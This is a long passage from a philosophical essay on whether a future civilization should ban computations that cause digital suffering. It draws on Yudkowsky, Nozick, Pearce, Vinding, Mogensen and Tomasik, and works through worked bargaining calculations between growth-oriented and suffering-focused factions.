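People also ask for realism when they imagine their own future. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* (2009) is part of a series of essays on "fun theory", which is about what kind of future people would enjoy living in. The essay considers an argument that every good life needs some pain, because a world without pain or sorrow would contain no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

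Yudkowsky replies that the best story and the best life are different things. Most people don't face assassins, for example, and their lives don't seem emptier for it. He also suggests that so many great stories are tragic because intense pain is much easier to cause than intense pleasure, and writers have to exaggerate everything to affect a reader. Happiness may not be intense enough for this, in which case people who could feel stronger pleasures might enjoy happier stories.

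He also raises the possibility that a story needs striving but not pain. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) recommends replacing drudgery with worthwhile challenges, and advises writers that characters who can make things difficult for each other will never have boringly easy lives. Rivals in a chess tournament, for example, do this without seriously harming each other.

George Orwell doubted that people could imagine happiness except as relief from effort or pain. He gave the example of a poor family in Dickens enjoying a roast goose. If he was right, a good feast might require some hunger first. Yudkowsky guesses that we could redesign people to enjoy every goose as much as they would after starving, without anyone having starved. He also mentions people born unable to feel pain, and says he has never heard that they find a lack of pleasure unbearable.

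Even so, Yudkowsky is hesitant about David Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, though he thinks it is probably feasible. He is more attracted to what he calls the path of courage, which would remove pain that destroys people, make people stronger, and keep other pain. There could still be broken legs and broken hearts, "but no broken people". He admits he may just be afraid of such a different world, and he reaches no firm conclusion.

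A reader commenting on *Serious Stories* asks whether a child who grew up in a world without pain should create the kind of pain that Yudkowsky is reluctant to remove. If not, his reluctance may partly be an attachment to the way things are. A civilization about to start a simulation is in the child's position, because the simulation contains no pain until someone puts it there.

### The experience machine

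In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. They would float in a tank, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would have good reasons not to plug in for life. We want to do things, not only have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

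Some of the reluctance may come from a preference for the familiar. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and many chose to stay.

But even if people are right to refuse the machine, that isn't a reason to want suffering. The person in the tank hasn't written a real novel or made a real friend. A real friend has to be conscious but doesn't have to be miserable, and people could write real novels in a world where nobody suffered. *31 Laws of Fun* similarly warns against offering people artificially perfect romantic partners, because dealing with other minds is a large part of what makes human life interesting.

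Some achievements do require a victim, since a rescue requires somebody to be in danger. Someone who carries a child out of a burning house and later learns that the child was a puppet hasn't saved anyone. But rescuers who care about the people they save won't want to endanger them for the chance to save them. Yudkowsky accepts that a good future will "run low on victims to be rescued" and suggests that people could care about friends, truth, freedom and common projects instead.

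### Volunteers and created characters

A woman who climbs Everest accepts cold, exhaustion and some risk of death. She chose to go and can usually turn back, and if she reaches the top, the achievement is hers. Suppose a novelist creates a conscious simulated climber who loses her toes to frostbite because it makes a better story. The simulated climber may feel the same pain as a real one would, but she never agreed to it, can't leave, and suffers for someone else's benefit.

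Yudkowsky's vision of a good future mostly excludes characters like her. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, people should shape their own lives and not be the "sculpted material" of more powerful beings.

A ban on all suffering computations would stop both climbers if they were digital. Suppose the volunteer's climb gives her 10 units of good and 2 units of suffering, while a painless version would give her 5 units of good. Then L, the loss from switching, is 5, and S, the suffering avoided, is 2. With a suffering weight of 1, the ban causes a net loss of 3 units. An exception for volunteers would avoid that net loss and still prevent the novelist from creating the other climber.

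Someone who can design a mind can also design it to consent, just as the novelist could create a climber who wanted to lose her toes. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They also warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to meet demand, forming an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented.

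A volunteer might also want to forget that she had volunteered, because danger feels different to someone who knows she can leave. But then, while in pain, she wouldn't know that she had agreed to it or that there was a way out. To protect people, an exception would probably have to be limited to those who already existed, understood what they were choosing and could stop at any time. People who worry mainly about severe suffering might accept the suffering this still allowed, since few volunteers would stay for torture if they could leave.

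### Characters without experience

Readers cry over characters in novels although the characters feel nothing. One reader of *Serious Stories* likes to see characters face real consequences and feel pain, but wants to visit their worlds, not live in them. For such readers, a convincing appearance of pain is usually enough.

Game characters are harder to make convincing because they have to respond to whatever the player does. If Greene is right, characters that behaved just like real people would probably be conscious.

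Another problem arises if Dennett is right that to suffer is to have one's hopes, plans and projects thwarted, with no further, private awfulness. He asks why the crushed hopes of a "zombie", a being that supposedly lacks consciousness, should matter less than a conscious person's. On his view, a character that really has elaborate hopes and sees them ruined is already suffering, so its programmers have no separate feeling to remove. Bostrom and Shulman leave open whether unconscious mimics of suffering are possible.

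Dennett's view is more reassuring about minor characters, because he thinks the capacity to suffer depends on wide-ranging and finely discriminating desires. A shopkeeper who exists only to sell swords needs hardly any such desires. A character can also express hopes that nobody has, as when a comfortable digital actor plays a grieving widow.

With substitutes like these, an audience would lose only the knowledge that the grief was real. That loss could still add up across a large audience. If a million viewers each got 0.001 units of extra enjoyment from knowing the grief was real, L would be 1,000. A classical utilitarian with no better alternative would then accept 100 units of real grief. Bostrom and Shulman's rule against creating suffering digital minds for entertainment would still forbid it. But viewers who care about suffering would probably enjoy the show less if they knew somebody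 was really in pain, so L would be negative for them.

Bostrom and Shulman say some limited harms to computer characters might be justified if treating humans or animals the same way would be permissible. But they expect fewer exceptions for digital minds, because it may be more feasible to design them to achieve important goals without suffering. They also note that people could object to a display of cruelty on grounds of dignity or symbolism even if nobody was hurt. A ban on suffering computations wouldn't cover such a display.

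### The demands that make a ban costly

People who care only about how a simulated world looks have little to lose from a ban, but those who want realistic behavior could lose a lot if that behavior depends on feelings. Simulated tadpoles and sword sellers seem unlikely to need feelings to behave realistically, but it is more plausible that injured lions and characters who could be a player's friends for years would.

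People who want real experiences could lose more under a ban, and not all of them are lovers of simulated nature. Someone who wants real friends wants people who can be disappointed and who would miss a friend who died. If most citizens of a future civilization are digital, their friendships and marriages will take place inside computers. A ban on all suffering computations would then apply to their own lives as well as to their games and stories. If a digital woman suffered because her husband had died, the computation that produced her grief would break the ban.

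Pearce would presumably be glad to see that grief disappear, while someone drawn to the path of courage might think that love without the risk of grief was worth less. Suppose an ordinary marriage contains 100 units of good and 5 units of grief, and a marriage without grief would contain 90 units of good. The good lost, L, is then 10 and the suffering avoided, S, is 5, so with a suffering weight of 1 the ban makes each marriage worse by 5 units. At any weight above 2, the couple would choose the marriage without grief even if there were no ban.

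## Mildly negative states

A ban on all suffering would also cover states much milder than grief. *Tranquilism* (Gloor 2017) lists things that slightly bother people on an ordinary day, such as uncomfortable shoes, thirst, boredom, itches, worries and work that takes effort. If most people are digital, a literal ban would forbid all of these, even in otherwise excellent lives.

Some mildly negative states might escape the ban under a narrower definition of suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) uses "suffering" only for a feeling that is bad overall at a given moment. Someone who enjoys an old song while missing the friend who used to sing it feels some sorrow, but isn't suffering in this sense. An hour of plain boredom would still count as suffering.

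### Why growth-oriented people might keep them

Mild pain can be a useful warning. *Serious Stories* points out that people born unable to feel pain have to check themselves often for cuts and burns. Yudkowsky's path of courage would keep the pain that keeps you from putting your finger in a fire, and the pain of having put a friend's finger there. He also considers boredom indispensable, because without it a civilization might repeat the same pleasant day forever.

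Unpleasant feedback may also help learning. Reducing Suffering cites early experiments in which rats learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and a report that bees learn faster when they are punished for wrong choices as well as rewarded for right ones. But the advantage may come from the information rather than the unpleasantness. With only two options, being told "wrong" reveals the right answer, while being told "right" may only reflect a lucky guess. A study with four options found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. A digital student could presumably receive the same information without finding it unpleasant.

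Difficulty can be valuable in other ways. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, an interview with David Pearce, Raal (2025) suggests that legal hurdles to divorce prevent rash decisions, and that dating apps may have devalued romance by making it so easy to find. Many people would also think less of an achievement that took no effort. But effort doesn't have to be unpleasant. Gloor describes flow, the state of being completely absorbed in a task, as free of anything bothersome. However, work feels effortless in flow, and most mathematicians would not describe being stuck on a proof for months that way.

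Grief is harder to replace. A mother whose child has died may have nothing to learn from her sadness, but many people would still think it was the right response. They would say that if she felt fine, she would be failing to take in what had happened. On this view, any painless substitute would be the wrong response, so a ban on suffering would take away something that better engineering couldn't replace. Classical utilitarians would keep grief only if it had good effects, such as making people take better care of each other.

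### Pearce's gradients of well-being

Pearce thinks that differences between degrees of happiness could guide behavior as pain does now. In BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay on one of his websites, he quotes David Hume, who suggested in 1779 that a thirsty animal could feel "a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain and would still look for water. The essay responds to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who says that emotion is a compass and that a compass stuck on north is worthless. Pearce agrees that people need a working compass, but he argues that the differences between feelings guide them, so the whole range of feelings could be happier.

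In the interview with Raal, Pearce suggests that if human experience now runs from −10 to +10, our descendants' might run from +70 to +100. Someone who touched a hot stove might drop from +90 to +72 and pull her hand away to get back to +90. Even at +72, she would feel far better than anyone alive today. Pearce is thinking mainly of changing human genes, and he doubts that digital computers can be conscious. But if they can, the same idea could apply to digital minds.

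There is some support for it in computer science. Tomasik points out on Reducing Suffering that adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best strategy for a simple reinforcement learner with a fixed lifespan. Suppose one plan brings rewards of −5 and 10, for a total of 5, and another brings 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If we add 80 to each reward, the totals become 165 and 162, and the first plan is still better by 3. The fixed lifespan matters because an agent that could choose how long to live would have a new reason to live longer. A plan that took three steps and earned a total of 4 would have lost to the first plan before the change, but would earn 244 after it.

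However, if the learner behaves exactly as it did before, it isn't clear why we should think it is any happier. The computer scientist Len Schubert illustrates the problem with an injured robot. If the robot enjoys nursing an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it enjoys narrowly avoiding injuries, it will look for danger. If it just enjoys feeling safe, it may neglect an injury it gets by accident. Its designers could instead raise all its feelings by the same amount until none was negative. But if the robot still yelled for help when it was hurt, Schubert thinks the pain would probably still be there. Tomasik agrees, because he thinks that what a mind feels depends on how it works, and that relabeling its rewards wouldn't change how it works.

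Pearce has better evidence in hyperthymic people, whose normal mood is unusually high. They still have better and worse days, and they pursue what makes them happiest. So people can be happier than average without losing their sense of what to pursue. But hyperthymic people don't show that anyone could do without negative feelings entirely, and Tomasik expects even very happy people to feel severe pain sometimes. He thinks suffering can probably be reduced dramatically but not eliminated, because a working civilization will always need some systems that respond to bad news much as animals in pain do.

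Pearce also suggests that machines could take over the unpleasant side of life. A device could monitor someone's body for damage and alert her to it, so that she never felt the pain. This would work well if the device felt nothing, but if Tomasik is right, a device that responded to damage as urgently as a brain does might itself be in pain, in which case she would have shifted her suffering to a suffering subroutine.

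Even if gradients of well-being worked perfectly, they wouldn't satisfy everyone who wants to keep grief. A widow whose well-being fell from +95 to +70 at her husband's funeral would notice the loss, but she would still feel better than anyone ever has.

### Suffering-focused views on small discomforts

According to Gloor's theory of tranquilism, a moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for one's current experience to be different, and stronger cravings are worse. So boredom, itches, and longing for a better meal while eating a good one are all bad. But someone who eats potatoes and wants nothing else is doing as well, at that moment, as someone enjoying a pizza. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* discusses tranquilism alongside similar views inspired by Epicurus, on which greater well-being means having fewer disturbances.

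Tranquilism could even object to Pearce's gradients. Gloor distinguishes between wants that come from reflection and needs that people can't help feeling, and tranquilism counts only the needs as bad. If the woman at the stove pulls her hand away because she can't bear to be at +72, she has a craving, however good she feels by today's standards, though she may have none if she does it only because she has decided to look after her hand.

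Taken alone, tranquilism implies that an empty world is in one respect better than a world where most people are happy and a few suffer. But Gloor offers it as a theory of the value of experiences, and allows that other things may matter more. A tranquilist could therefore think that a difficult proof was worth some frustration because finishing it was one of the mathematician's goals.

Others are stricter. Vinding quotes Schopenhauer's version of a line by Petrarch, "A thousand pleasures do not compensate for one pain." Pearce, a negative utilitarian, considers a blissful utopia where one pinprick is about to occur. He would allow the pinprick, but only because people's fear of being wiped out to prevent it would be much worse.

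Vinding also doubts that creating happiness can justify imposing even a pinprick on someone. He gives the example of two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride, the other would find it very unpleasant, and neither would mind missing it. Vinding thinks common sense favors keeping both off.

It also matters whether the pain and the pleasure belong to the same person. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes someone at the beach who walks barefoot over hot sand to swim and thinks the pain is worth it. It then asks whether you would use 10 percent of a supercomputer to create separate moments of walking on hot sand and the other 90 percent to create separate moments of swimming. No one who felt the sand would get to swim. That pain is much harder to justify, though it is just as intense. So someone might accept boredom in a digital person's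 good life but object to a subroutine that was only ever bored.

### Where extreme suffering begins

Vinding's main concern is suffering that people find so unbearable that they couldn't consent to it however hard they tried. The sufferers must also believe, at least briefly, that no good could outweigh it. Vinding would prioritize preventing such suffering over everything else. One example is Dax Cowart, who was badly burned in a gas explosion in 1973 and was treated for 14 months against his will. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy, but he still wished the doctors had let him die.

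The Center on Long-Term Risk asks readers to choose between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. Some people would choose the second option, but those who refuse it evidently think that, at least for them, even forty years of bliss couldn't make up for the torture.

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) gives a more formal argument about whole lives. It assumes that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million of these barely bad lives, then ten would be no worse than ten million, and so on for any number, which contradicts the assumption. So one tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad ones. The argument also assumes that however many happy lives there are, enough barely bad lives would outweigh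 them. It follows that no number of happy lives can make up for a single tortured one.

The proof also relies on some general assumptions about comparing populations, such as that any two can be ranked. Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept the conclusion, and thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to favor human extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that someone who accepts the conclusion need not favor extinction, because they may also think that killing people is very bad. The comments add that the threshold could be suffering far more severe than that of the neglected child in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city that depends on the child's misery.

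Any such threshold raises the question of how to treat suffering just below it. *Against negative utilitarianism* starts with one headache containing 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches with 99,999 units each would presumably be worse, and 25 with 99,998 units each would be worse again. After 99,900 steps, each headache contains only 100 units, but the number of headaches has almost 70,000 digits. If each step makes things worse, these mild headaches are together worse than the original one. Anyone who thinks the original headache is worse than any number of mild ones has to reject at least one of the steps.

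One reply is that suffering becomes rapidly harder to outweigh as it approaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is at an intensity of 10, suffering of intensity x might need x/(10 − x) units of happiness to outweigh it, which is 1 unit at an intensity of 5, 9 units at 9 and 999 units at 9.99. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but defenders of the view still have to say that suffering at 10 is worse than any amount of suffering at 9.99. Vinding accepts this kind of conclusion in theory, even for a split second of unbearable suffering. One advantage, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* points out, is that people who give extreme suffering overriding priority never have to choose torture to prevent a large number of minor pains.

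### Four versions of the ban

These disagreements affect what each group would want from a ban. The table compares four versions.

| What the ban forbids | What the growth-oriented side loses | What tranquilism gains | What Vinding's view gains | What a view that no happiness can make up for a tortured life gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any negative state | Useful warnings, hard-won achievements and fitting grief, unless good substitutes exist | Everything, if the ban covers all cravings | Its main aim, plus relief from milder suffering | Everything, plus much that it doesn't need |
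| Any life that is bad overall | Useful subroutines with bad lives, and accurate replays that include such lives | Fewer cravings, though many remain in good lives | Less extreme suffering, though some remains in good lives | Everything |
| Suffering above a set intensity | Intense grief and other severe but useful pain, depending on the limit | An end to the strongest cravings | Its main aim, with a safety margin if the limit is low enough | Most of what it wants, though long lives of milder misery may remain |
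| Extreme suffering only | Mainly accurate simulations of atrocities, battles and other horrors | An end to the very worst cravings | Its main aim, but with little margin for error | Most of what it wants, with the same exception |

The two sides would need to agree on what makes a life bad overall. Tranquilism doesn't count pleasure as a good that can make up for cravings, so by that standard alone even an otherwise wonderful life with one dull afternoon would be slightly bad. A ban on bad lives would then forbid almost as much as a ban on every negative state. If happiness can make up for suffering, the same ban would have allowed Cowart's life, including the burns, as long as the rest was good enough.

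An intensity limit avoids this problem, but people would have to decide where to set it. A limit just below torture would let a programmer run endless suffering that was almost as bad as torture. Vinding warns that it is hard to tell from the outside whether someone can bear their suffering, and that intense pain usually becomes unbearable if it goes on long enough. So people who worry mainly about extreme suffering have a reason to ask for a lower limit, which could still allow boredom.

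Forbidding boredom and frustration could require the growth-oriented side to give up a great deal. Suppose a digital woman spends a good year learning the violin, and her practice includes 0.1 units of frustration. If she had the skill installed overnight instead, she would avoid the frustration but lose 3 units of the good she gets from learning it herself. In the earlier test, L is 3 and S is 0.1, so with w = 1 a ban causes a net loss of 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 units. Only someone who weighs suffering more than 30 times as heavily as happiness would prefer the overnight installation.

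The painful algorithm discussed earlier caused 15 units of suffering, and the growth-oriented side lost 5 units by giving it up, or a third of a unit for each unit of suffering avoided. In the violinist's case, it would lose 29 units for each unit avoided, 87 times as much. Milder suffering cancels less of L, so a ban on every negative state can cause the largest losses in the cases where it prevents the least suffering. If Pearce's gradients let the violinist learn just as well without any frustration, L would fall to zero and the growth-oriented side would lose nothing.

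Someone who agreed with Schopenhauer would still want the ban to cover the violinist, and so would a tranquilist who cared only about experiences. So would anyone who gave every kind of suffering a weight above 29, since they would value avoiding her frustration at more than 2.9 units. But many people who give extreme suffering a weight of 100 may give mild frustration a weight close to 1, and they would have no reason to give anything up to have the ban cover her.

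Even people who want the strictest ban would have to set priorities if they had a limited amount to offer. With just over 290 units, they could persuade the growth-oriented side to spare 100 violinists their frustration, which would prevent 10 units of suffering. The same offer could instead replace 58 painful algorithms and prevent 870 units. A tranquilist should therefore start with the algorithms too.

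## What an agreement is worth when both sides already want the ban

The amounts of compensation calculated so far, such as the 5 units for giving up a painful algorithm, each cover one kind of computation. A bargain over the whole future would cover many things at once, and how the two sides divided the gains would depend on what each could expect without a deal. If the growth-oriented side would ban suffering computations anyway, the suffering-focused side can expect a better outcome without a deal, so it can ask for more when negotiating.

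### Dividing the gains

In the appendix to his essay on compromise, Tomasik works out an unequal version of the race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent. Victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, so without a deal the ecologists can expect 80 and the welfarists 20. The same numbers could apply to a stronger growth-oriented side and a weaker suffering-focused side.

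Let x be the suffering-focused side's score and y the growth-oriented side's. Tomasik's formula for the best available deals is y = 100 − x²/100. The growth-oriented side loses little from its first concessions. Raising x from 0 to 10 lowers y by 1 point, while raising x from 90 to 100 lowers y by 19.

The two fallbacks limit x to between 20 and about 44.7. Any deal on the curve in that range could hold. As Tomasik points out, once one side has fixed its demand, the other does best by asking for exactly what remains, since asking for less gets it less and asking for more loses the deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, (x − 20)(y − 80).

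Tomasik tries values of x in steps of 2 and finds the largest product at about (34, 88). To find the maximum exactly, we can substitute the formula for y into the product and set the derivative to zero, which gives 3x² − 40x − 2,000 = 0, so x is about 33.3 and y about 88.9. The suffering-focused side gains 13.3 points over its fallback, and the growth-oriented side gains 8.9.

It doesn't matter that the two sides' points measure different things, because doubling every score on one side's scale would double every product, and the same deal would still have the largest one. But other bargaining rules, based on different ideas of a reasonable split, can lead to different deals.

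### If the winner would impose the ban anyway

Suppose instead that if the growth-oriented side won, it would ban suffering computations without being asked, and that this would be worth 15 points (an invented number) to the suffering-focused side.

The suffering-focused side's fallback is now 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 32. The curve of best deals starts at (15, 100), because the suffering-focused side gets 15 points even when the growth-oriented side gets everything it wants. If the curve otherwise keeps its shape, it becomes y = 100 − (x − 15)²/72.25 for x of at least 15. The Nash solution is then about (43.3, 88.9).

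| | Growth-oriented side wouldn't ban | Growth-oriented side would ban anyway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering-focused side's fallback | 20 | 32 |
| Suffering-focused side's score in the deal | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| Growth-oriented side's fallback | 80 | 80 |
| Growth-oriented side's score in the deal | 88.9 | 88.9 |

The suffering-focused side ends up 10 points better off than before, but the ban doesn't count as a concession by the growth-oriented side. That side still has to give up 11.1 of its 100 points by offering something else, such as settling fewer planets with wildlife or handing over some stars.

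If the suffering-focused side accepted the ban and nothing else, it would get 15 points, less than half its fallback. The growth-oriented side would get all 100. It would have persuaded its rival to stop competing in exchange for a ban it was going to adopt anyway.

A more valuable ban wouldn't help if both sides already want it. If the ban is worth 40 points to the suffering-focused side, that side's fallback rises to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52, so the ban alone is 12 points short. Any ban worth less than 100 would fall short, because the suffering-focused side would be giving up its chance of winning and getting nothing new in return. But if the growth-oriented side would not otherwise have imposed the ban, the suffering-focused side's fallback stays at 20. A ban worth 40 points could then be enough on its own, since Tomasik's original curve gives the growth-oriented side 84, above its fallback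 of 80.

These results also depend on the new curve's assumption that a growth-oriented side that already wants the ban can still make other concessions at little loss to itself. If the ban was the only such concession, the best deals might lie on a straight line from (15, 100) to (100, 0). The fallback of (32, 80) is on that line, so neither side could gain without the other losing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that mutual gains will be especially unlikely between views that both value resources in proportion to their quantity, unless the same resources can serve both.

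An agreement may also achieve little if the two sides care almost equally about suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) imagines two superpowers with equal chances of controlling the future. One would allow X suffering and the other 1.02X, so the expected amount is 1.01X. The essay assumes that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, or by about one part in a thousand. The figures are deliberately cautious, and a thousandth of a cosmic amount of suffering could still be enormous.

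So far we have assumed that the growth-oriented side would certainly impose the ban if it won. If there were only a 50 percent chance that it would, the suffering-focused side's fallback would be 26. A binding promise to impose the ban would raise that fallback to 32, even if the growth-oriented side lost nothing by making the promise. People who want a ban might fail to impose or keep one for several reasons.

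### When everyone would rather someone else abstained

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilizations and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If they act separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilizations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of happy civilizations in exchange for one galaxy of simulations, and is a thousand times better off.

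The happy civilizations are a moral public good, meaning something many people want to exist for moral reasons but that each would rather others provide. The absence of suffering can be one too. Suppose each of a million owners wants to rerun their own life in a simulation with different choices, which is worth 1,000 units to them. Each simulation also causes some suffering, which every owner counts as a loss of 1 unit. Their own simulation makes each owner 999 units better off, so they all run one. But each owner also loses a unit for every other owner's simulation, so they all end up 999,000 units worse off than if nobody had run one.

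These owners would all vote for a ban, although none of them would give up suffering computations alone. An owner who alone promised not to run them would lose 999 units, so the promise would be a real concession. But the best thing to offer in return is the same promise from the other owners. If the owners can arrange that among themselves, the suffering-focused side would get the ban without making a deal. If the owners need outside help, they should be willing to give something in return for it.

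With only 500 owners, each would gain 1,000 units from their own simulation and lose 500 from the suffering in all the simulations. A ban would leave each of them worse off, so accepting it would be a real concession even though their values hadn't changed. Forethought argues, for a similar reason, that moral public goods will get more funding if many people share power and can coordinate.

Free-riding also requires people to want something for themselves. Two classical utilitarians who care equally about flourishing everywhere would judge a simulation the same way no matter which of them ran it. If L − wS were negative, each would refuse to run it, whatever the other did.

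Voluntary contracts may not solve the problem. Forethought considers 1,000 people who can each sign a contract to pay $1 towards a moral public good. The contract takes effect only if at least 900 sign, and the good is then worth $9 to each person. Anyone who expects enough others to sign does better by staying out. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. Requiring every signature would remove the incentive to stay out, but one eccentric person could then block the contract by refusing to sign.

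Larger populations can do even worse. In one case with 100 million people, each person would pay $1 for a good worth $900 to them, but the chance of success is only 0.001 percent. People who expected such a deal might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would expect them to pay. For these reasons, Forethought prefers governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. A legal ban on suffering computations would work similarly, since it would bind people who hoped to be the exception.

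### Who pays and who gives something up

The people who want to buy a ban could also have a free-rider problem. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. A minority could buy better treatment for digital beings in the same way, but each member might prefer to let the others pay.

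The people who agree to the ban may be giving up something that only others value. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but that a minority does. Suppose 90 percent of growth-oriented people have no use for painful simulations, and the other 10 percent want to simulate history faithfully, including its suffering. The 90 percent could agree to a ban on everyone's behalf and receive stars in return, while the 10 percent bore the whole loss.

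The ban would then prevent suffering and someone would lose something real, but the people who received stars for agreeing to it would not be making a concession. If they would have outvoted the lovers of history anyway, the suffering-focused side would be giving up the stars for nothing. It would do better to offer them for something the majority wouldn't otherwise do. If the rules let the lovers of history veto the ban, they could demand the stars for themselves.

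### Promises that outlast the people who make them

A growth-oriented civilization might impose the ban sincerely and drop it a thousand years later. In a deliberately cautious calculation, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an AI that has human values only a 5 percent chance of preserving them indefinitely. Tomasik also thinks it would be very hard to preserve the goals of minds that keep learning for billions of years.

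In the example, suppose a ban the growth-oriented side adopts without being asked has a one-in-three chance of lasting, and a ban that lapses is worth nothing. The ban is then worth 5 points to the suffering-focused side instead of 15, which lowers that side's fallback from 32 to 24. If the growth-oriented side won, making the ban permanent would be worth 10 points to the suffering-focused side.

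Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government could train an advanced AI to understand and enforce a constitution, give it enough power to do so, and store copies in several places. From time to time, the government could reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. This would be like being able to ask Madison and Hamilton how to interpret the US Constitution today. People might also make their own preferences permanent, or design their descendants to share them.

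If today's growth-oriented people are sure that their successors would be wrong to drop the ban, they lose nothing by binding those successors to it, and they might want to even without a deal. Their promise then isn't a concession, although it gives the suffering-focused side something it might not otherwise get. But if they think their successors might discover good reasons to allow some suffering, a permanent promise is a real concession.

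Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) treats that drawback as serious, because people might sign such agreements before they are wise enough to understand them. It suggests letting an AI model chosen by both parties void a badly conceived deal. The parties could also renegotiate in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

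A review would make the ban easier to promise but less valuable to the suffering-focused side. The stronger party can insist on better terms at the review, and after 30 years of rapid change the growth-oriented side might hold all the power.

### When to make the deal, and how to keep it

Both fallbacks in the example depend on uncertainty about who will win. Once the growth-oriented side has won, its rival has no chance of victory left to trade. The rival gets 15 points if the winner wants the ban and nothing otherwise.

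Forethought's essay on early agreements gives an example of how much the parties can lose by waiting. Two great powers each have a 50 percent chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise end up with 1. If each cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, that gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. This gain from sharing shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

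On the other hand, a small movement that expects to grow may not want to settle early. Tomasik, who thinks concern for wild animals could grow a lot, compares the decision to a startup's choice about when to sell. Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market value was lower than that.

An early deal also has to hold after one side no longer needs it. In the Nash solution, a growth-oriented side that won could raise its score from 88.9 to 100 by breaking the deal. Forethought suggests that rivals could prevent this by growing at the same pace, so that neither could ever overpower the other. They could also put AI systems in charge of retaliating against violations, or jointly build a neutral force to uphold the agreement. Nobody has tried any of this on the necessary scale, and Forethought is unsure whether it would work.

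A ban that the winner already wants doesn't need to be enforced when the winner takes power, because breaking it would gain the winner nothing. But the winner would gain by keeping the stars and planets it promised to hand over. The suffering-focused side should therefore worry most about enforcing the deal's real concessions.

### Rivals who don't want the ban

Someone who wants a ban may still refuse to follow it alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to ice hockey, where players have supported a rule requiring helmets even though they chose not to wear them when there was no rule. A player who wears a helmet may give a small advantage to those who don't. If everyone has to wear one, nobody has that advantage and all the players are safer.

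The essay uses this comparison to discuss small "rogue" groups of AI developers, who may not share most countries' concern about suffering. It also expresses doubt that humane standards for computation could survive in a lawless, competitive world. A growth-oriented group that shares the aversion to suffering would lose little by promising to follow a ban that also applied to all its rivals. Promising to follow the ban whatever its rivals did would be a real concession, but Buhler's race between settlers suggests that it could be a bad deal for the suffering-focused side.

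A universal ban also needs enforcement, which takes resources. A growth-oriented side that would never run a suffering computation itself might not police the galaxies of people who would. If it promised to devote a tenth of its resources to policing, it could be giving up a great deal, but only the amount beyond what it would have devoted without an agreement would be a concession.

### Checking that nobody breaks it

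Such policing would be very slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, is about 110 million light-years across. Tomasik imagines distant galaxies sending digital representatives by radio to a congress at its center. The representatives would take up to 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take just as long to travel back.

The congress could send inspectors home with those decisions, but a galaxy that was breaking the rules might destroy the inspectors. Tomasik doubts that anyone could reliably find out if this happened. Having members of every faction in every galaxy might work better, because they could watch each other locally. The parties could also agree on the terms before the first spacecraft left, and send the same mixture of values everywhere.

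*Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that star systems might be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever got them first could keep them indefinitely. If so, a violator would be hard to remove even after an inspector caught them. The suffering-focused side might then prefer to own some stars itself, or to have its own people living in each system, rather than trust distant owners to keep their promises.

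Accepting inspectors could be a concession even when accepting the ban isn't. A growth-oriented civilization that would never choose to run a suffering computation would lose nothing under the ban, but inspectors might still slow its computers, learn its secrets or read its citizens' private thoughts. If it would not have let them in without a deal, the suffering-focused side has a reason to offer something in return for access. Inspectors could catch careless violations as well as deliberate ones, so access could be useful even if the civilization's promise was sincere.

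But inspection can only show what a civilization is running now, not what it would have run without the agreement, so it can't solve Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Ord thinks that problem is smaller for parties who know each other well enough to trust each other's sincere judgments about what they would otherwise have done, but civilizations in distant galaxies are unlikely to know each other that well.

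### Threats

The fallbacks so far assume that neither side would set out to hurt the other. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gave her resources. Whether or not he gave in, Bob would probably think the world was worse than if Alice had never existed.

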